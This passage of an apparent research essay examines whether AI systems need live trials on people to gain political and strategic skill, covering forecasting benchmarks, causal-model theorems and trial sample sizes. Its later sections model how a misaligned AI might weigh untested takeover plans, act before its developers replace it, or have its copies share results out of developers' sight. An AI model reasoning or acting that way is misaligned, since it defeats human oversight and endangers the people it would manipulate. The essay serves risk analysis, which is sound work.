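GPT-5 was less efficient with the machine and four objects. Samiei and colleagues count 32 possible explanations, so the lower limit is five tests. GPT-5 used about ten in its successful attempts at the harder rule, while testing every combination of objects would have taken only 15.

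A planner may also need less than the complete causal model. If the best plan under each of the 1,000 models is one of the same four, the planner only has to find out which of those four is right, and the limit falls to two trials.

### Why trials on people take more

Emadi assumes that each trial reveals the exact distribution of results, but notes that estimating it may require many samples. Real trials are noisy. Suppose innocent officials sometimes pass documents on, so that a quarter of the investigator's trials point to the wrong half. A perfect yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information, but an answer that is wrong a quarter of the time gives only 0.19 bits, so finding the leaker reliably takes at least about 50 trials instead of ten. If the answers are wrong 45% of the time, it takes about 1,400.

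A campaign can make each trial's result more reliable by including more people. But ten trials would involve 400,000 people at 40,000 per trial, the figure given earlier for an effect of one percentage point. Knowing how to experiment therefore greatly reduces the number of trials an AI needs, but hardly changes the number of people needed for each one.

The true model must also be among the N that the AI considers, and it must stay true during the trials. For example, a leaker who notices that the versions differ may stop leaking, or pass on somebody else's copy. How long each trial takes can matter more than how many are needed, because an AI that uses each result to choose the next trial has to wait for it. Ten rounds of testing messages online might take days, while ten national elections would take decades.

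The records may not narrow the possibilities much to begin with. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested language models' knowledge of the American population against ten large datasets on subjects such as income, health and crime, and the models did poorly. Plečko and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge of interventions is limited too, since a model that misjudges how common something is can't be relied on to predict how an action would change it. An AI with access to the datasets could correct its estimates of how common things are without running trials.

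### What a competent agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that knows how its environment has changed but cannot retrain. The paper proves that if the agent still makes good decisions across a wide range of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible.

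The proof works by inferring the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can bet at even odds that a certain resident will vote. It knows that the campaign will visit the resident with probability q and will otherwise close the polling station. In Northfield, 55% of people vote after a visit, so the agent should bet on a vote only if q × 0.55 is more than a half, which requires q to be above about 91%. In Southfield, where 70% vote after a visit, q has to be above about 71%. The value of q at which a good agent changes its bet therefore reveals the true effect of a visit. An agent that knew only the campaign's file, which is identical in both towns, would have to change its bet at the same value of q in each, so it would sometimes be wrong.

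*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. Such an agent's choices must contain a model of how its actions change the world. Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent can handle goals with up to 51 steps, succeeding at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The model's estimate of the action's chance of success is then within 10.5 percentage points of the true value. With up to 201 steps, the margin falls to 5.3 points. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model.

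Both theorems assume a competent agent and imply what it must know, however it learned it, so neither shows that passive data are enough to build the model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. In the 2025 paper's experiment, the agents learned from data in which actions had been random, much like a randomised log. The theorems are therefore more useful as a warning that an AI that keeps succeeding in new political circumstances without retraining probably has a good causal model, even if nobody has seen it experiment.

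The theorems' assumptions are also far from political reality. The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as bets, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, that the rules never change, and that every situation can eventually be reached from every other. The last assumption fails in politics, where a government can't undo a lost war. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything relevant and extends the result to less general agents.

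Richens and colleagues also argue that if an agent cannot feasibly learn a good enough model in advance, it will need to learn partly from live interaction, and can learn no faster than the environment responds.

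## Does the need for live trials slow dangerous strategic competence?

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI systems need live interaction with the world to learn most skills other than programming. If so, AI systems that automate AI research inside a data centre would keep improving on their developers' tests without getting much better at running companies or winning elections.

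### Why practice might have to be live

Reed observes that AI systems are good at what they have practised. They outscored law graduates on the bar exam when they were still far from able to work as lawyers. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure. Reed infers that skills do not transfer easily, because otherwise developers would not have to add them one at a time. Persuasion is at least a partial counterexample, because most of chatbots' effect on political opinions came from skill they had before anyone trained them on measured changes of opinion.

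Practice requires data, and Reed argues that for most tasks the data do not exist. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, but people who negotiate with the Houthis do not publish a record of each step. What the internet has on such tasks is mostly commentary. A model that reads strategy guides to the card game Dominion learns to write advice that looks good but may not win games. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary. A more efficient learning method would not solve the problem, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some.

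This claim seems too strong for politics as a whole, because parliaments publish their votes and reports of field experiments record what somebody did and what followed. It is more convincing for private bargaining, where offers and the reasons for them often stay secret for decades.

Reed also doubts that simulation can replace live trials, because developers who do not understand a task cannot tell whether a simulator of it is any good. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard test. An AI trying to make its successor better at becoming president would have to rely on what Reed calls a "Become-POTUS eval", with no election to check the scores against.

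Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they do in a market, and he argues that this information does not exist until the market produces it. He compares an AI leaving the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning every round, and his plans are useless about five minutes into the game.

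The earlier cases support a weaker version of this argument. Most of the practice took place in simulation, and simulated players based on records were good enough to produce a strong Diplomacy program and a popular rule for sharing money. But researchers could not tell a good simulator from a bad one until they tested the results in live trials with people.

An AI might not need political skill in advance if it could learn fast enough once it was out in the world. Reed replies that developers could not perfect such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The agents that learned from recordings how to experiment are some evidence against him, because they applied the method to systems they had never seen. But those systems had at most ten variables and no opponents.

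### Long plans and chaotic systems

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would help much with long plans, even for an AI that had practised. Their GPT-3-era essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* compares strategy to weather forecasting. Complex weather models beat simple ones for some days ahead, but further out they do no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people interact unpredictably over years. If they are right, an AI would have a large advantage in engineering but only a small one in leadership.

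Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of the largest companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, who score about 3 standard deviations above average. But the scores only show that companies and voters also value other qualities, and an AI might have those too.

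A long plan doesn't always need a long forecast. A farmer who can check the weather every morning doesn't have to predict the whole season, and a strategist who can change course needs to forecast only as far as the next decision. Barak and Edelman's argument applies best to plans with an irreversible early step, such as starting a war.

They also point out that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. About 35% of ten-step attempts will reach the end, but only about 0.5% of fifty-step attempts will. A chess program can return to the same position and try another move, but an agent can't do this with a real government.

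### Two predictions about human limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to limit how fast an AI can experiment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours. The cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. New knowledge about economic policy would probably require experiments on people or organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies will not, and should not, let developers expand these rapidly. But the secret trial on Reddit shows that experimenters do not always ask for permission.

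Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in both areas cannot be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit.

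Researchers have barely tested the prediction about persuasion. Chatbots have changed people's opinions and persuaded them to sign petitions and make small donations, but these things require little sacrifice. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, such results are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous.

### Learning methods that transfer

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought. Davidson expects AI researchers, human or automated, to find learning methods that need far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice Waymo's cars needed. An AI that could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a method that works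 in other areas too. It could then practise mostly on artificial tasks, and a small sample of real ones might be enough to confirm that the method works.

The teenager has also spent years watching traffic and moving around, so 20 hours understates their experience. But a language model that has read about politics has background experience of a kind too. A more important difference is that a political opponent may be trying to make the AI fail, while other drivers are not trying to make the learner crash.

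Reed told Transformer that even ambitious efforts to collect the missing data would be slow. If every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he said, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add up to several years. Davidson thinks money will overcome them, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, or whether it could take five years, 20 years or longer.

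The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks learning efficiency can improve and sees no reason why it should stop at the human level. It also regards social knowledge as a skill like any other. Some people become very good at it by reading history and dealing with others, and few of them run formal experiments.

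According to the same reply, ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, so the question is how efficient a learner would have to be to extract something useful from them. This contradicts Reed less than it may seem to, because his argument is about AI systems isolated in a data centre, and he expects deployment to provide the missing data. If he is right, deployment is already providing that data for any skill that people exercise while talking to a chatbot.

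Some of those conversations probably cover strategy too. A user who asks how to answer a landlord's threat may come back a week later with the landlord's reply, which gives the operator a record of the advice and its result. But such records are incomplete, because people whose problem went away may never mention it again. They also cover dealings with landlords much more often than dealings with foreign ministers. Reed and Davidson disagree about whether skill in one carries over to the other.

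### Testing the prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is easier to check. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them on most things, writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that he has found no decisive refutation of it. He calls it a test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion.

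In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench, the institute's test, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

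Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams consistently did better than individuals in earlier randomised trials, which matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

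Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. When GPT-4.5, an older model, could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench results, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably did better. Copying a good forecast is sensible, but it would not help a strategist with a secret plan, because no market would have a price for that plan.

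Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with current human forecasts. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports the professionals' average lead in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
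| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 93% of the time. But four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the individual rankings.

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In September 2026, an AI won for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. Metaculus's own forecasters had given this a 15% chance earlier that summer, according to Astral Codex Ten.

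A single win is weak evidence because luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. The bot that came third in spring had fallen to about 40th by the middle of the summer contest. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind that bot, compares the contests to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August, which is harder to attribute to luck.

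*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" seems premature. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and the best evidence so far shows a tie. Many of the forecasting questions were also not geopolitical, such as one in the *FutureEval Spring Results* about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

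The trend in the bots' scores is a bigger problem for the prediction than their current level. If the remaining error were irreducible, the scores should level off near those of the professionals. The AI Futures Project notes that anyone in 1980 who took the best forecasters of the time as the limit would have picked professional pundits, and superforecasters later surpassed them. Alexander expects two more years of results to be decisive.

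### Forecasting an event and choosing an action

Even a perfect forecaster of events may not know what an action would change. In Northfield, a forecaster who knew whom the canvassers had visited could give those people a 70% chance of voting and everyone else a 40% chance, and be exactly right on average.

The same forecaster might still wrongly believe that the visits had won votes. No forecasting contest would expose this mistake, because forecasters are scored only on their predictions of what actually happens.

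Alexander describes a similar problem with conditional prediction markets, where bets count only if some condition comes true, such as a party choosing a particular candidate. He thinks no set of rules can make the price express the causal claim people usually care about. He suggests asking an AI directly about the causal claim, even though there may be no sure way to grade its answer. Randomised trials can be used to grade such answers, so forecasts of trial results are better evidence of strategic knowledge than a win in the Metaculus Cup.

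Accurate forecasts would still help a strategist see where an action might matter, for example by showing which seats in a parliament are close or when a coalition is about to break up. De Neufville argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI systems can quickly explore many changes that might affect an outcome, but nobody has measured how often their answers are right.

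Forecasting also fits Reed's view that AI gets good at what it can practise. Elections and wars take place whether or not an AI predicts them, and each one provides feedback without a live trial. Bots could therefore reach the level of professionals without influencing anyone. But the feedback comes mainly from short-term forecasts. The spring contest's questions covered events between January and May 2026, so we can learn little from the results about plans that take ten years.

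### How many people a trial takes

Where an AI does need live trials, the number of people required depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose half of all people would sign a petition anyway, and a new message raises this to 51%. A standard trial design limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is

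n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who sign without the new message, and p₂ is the share who sign with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group.

That is 78,400 in total, almost twice the 40,000 given earlier for measuring a one-point effect with a standard error of half a point. A trial of 40,000 would detect the effect only about half the time.

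| Increase from 50% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

When researchers tried covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use, it had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. A trial needs about a hundred times as many people to detect an effect one tenth as large.

These numbers are small for a service with a billion users. A trial of a one-point effect would involve about one user in 12,800, so the service could run more than 12,000 such trials at once without putting anyone in two of them. If each trial took a week, the service could test more than 600,000 messages in a year. It could even measure effects of a tenth of a point, though only in about 127 trials at a time.

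The company that runs the service can run live trials much more easily than the AI can. A chatbot in one conversation normally cannot see what its copies are saying to other people or compare the results. To run a trial, it would need access to the logs or a hidden way for copies to share their results, and developers might detect either. But an AI might not have to run the trial itself. If the company trains it on the logs, it can learn from variation in its own replies that nobody planned as an experiment.

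The trial also has to measure the right outcome. If a chatbot's operator wants to influence votes but can observe only signatures, a huge number of users may just help it learn very precisely what affects signatures.

### Plans that can be tried only once

A fundraising campaign consists of many similar requests, so a strategist can test one version on some donors and use the results on others. A coup depends on whether particular officers obey orders on a particular night, and nobody can randomise that night or run it again.

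Even a trial that included every country would be too small to detect modest effects of plans aimed at governments. The United Nations has 193 members. If a strategist could try a diplomatic tactic on half of them and leave the other half alone, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 20 percentage points or more. The governments would also talk to each other, which would spoil the comparison.

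A failed trial can also reveal a secret plan. Suppose a conspirator has two ways of approaching army officers, one that wins over 80% of them and one that wins over 70%, and everyone who refuses reports the approach. To find out which works better, the conspirator would have to try each on about 290 officers. On average, 145 of the 580 officers would report the conspirator, and the first report could end the plot. The conspirator could practise by asking for harmless favours instead, but would then have to assume that people respond to requests for treason as they do to requests for favours.

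Many political plans combine steps that can be tested repeatedly with steps that can't. An election campaign can test its advertisements on thousands of voters, and modestly better advertisements may be enough to win a close race. But it can't test how the rival party will respond to a scandal in the final week. An AI could therefore become very good at the repeatable parts of politics while still having to guess at decisive moments, as human campaign managers do.

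The need for live trials may slow an AI with many users by only days or weeks when it is learning repeatable steps. Testing whole strategies over a series of elections would still take years, though an AI active in many countries would wait less. If a plan can be tried only once, the AI can't test the whole plan beforehand. It can improve only indirectly, by learning from similar cases or testing parts of the plan, so the lack of full trials mainly lowers the plan's chance of success.

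### Acting without validation

People sometimes act despite a low chance of success. Governments start wars and revolutionaries take up arms without testing their plans, and many lose. Reed kept making detailed plans for Twilight Imperium after many of them had failed. He expects the typical misaligned AI that leaves a data centre to fail in much the same way, which implies that it would still try.

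Whether an AI tries an untested plan depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it gains 10 if a plan succeeds and loses 1 if the plan fails. It should try any plan with a chance of success above one in eleven. If trials could raise a plan's chance from 20% to 60%, its expected gain would rise from 1.2 to 5.6. The AI should therefore wait for the trials unless it thinks there is more than a 79% chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime, for example because its developers replace it.

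An AI that needs live trials would often wait before acting, giving its developers more time to notice the trials. But this holds only where useful trials are possible. If the AI's plan depends on a single event, it may have nothing to learn by waiting. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon also has a reason to act at once.

This calculation assumes that the AI knows how likely its plan is to succeed. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. If an AI thought a plan had a 50% chance of success when the real chance was 5%, it would make an attempt that a better-informed AI would reject. Lack of practice could therefore increase the number of attempts while making each one less likely to work.

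Failed attempts can do serious damage, and with enough attempts, one may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would probably not be independent, since copies of the same model would make similar mistakes and people would take precautions after the first failure. That failure would also be, in effect, a live trial from which both the AI and the people opposing it could learn.

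### Rivals have the same problem

An AI can win a contest with an untested strategy if that strategy is better than its opponents'. Human leaders also get little practice at the most important decisions. A president may face one nuclear crisis, and will know about such crises mostly from history books and advisers.

A small advantage in judgement can grow over several decisions. If a plan needs five correct choices, a planner who is right 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time, and one who is right 75% of the time succeeds 24% of the time. The better planner succeeds over a third more often, although both usually fail.

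Barak and Edelman argue that an AI's relevant opponents are people who have AI systems to help them with short tasks. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a company run entirely by AI. If long-term strategy is mostly guesswork for everybody, the AI-run company would have little advantage. A reader of their essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people could not match. But the AI would also have to recognise that strategy among many that merely looked good, which is difficult without trials.

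People also have some advantages in running trials. A government can openly test a policy in one region, and its officials have private information missing from an AI's training data. But nobody has practised against an AI that plans as well as the best human strategists. Defenders would have to rely on exercises and simulations, with the same risk of preparing for an opponent who behaves differently from the real one.

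The balance also depends on whether the AI systems that advise people are on their side. If a government's advisers are copies of the model it is trying to restrain, they may share that model's aims, and its officials may have no other adviser as capable. Access to people's reactions is also unequal. A company whose chatbot talks with a billion people can test a message on 78,400 of them in a week, while most governments would have to commission a survey.
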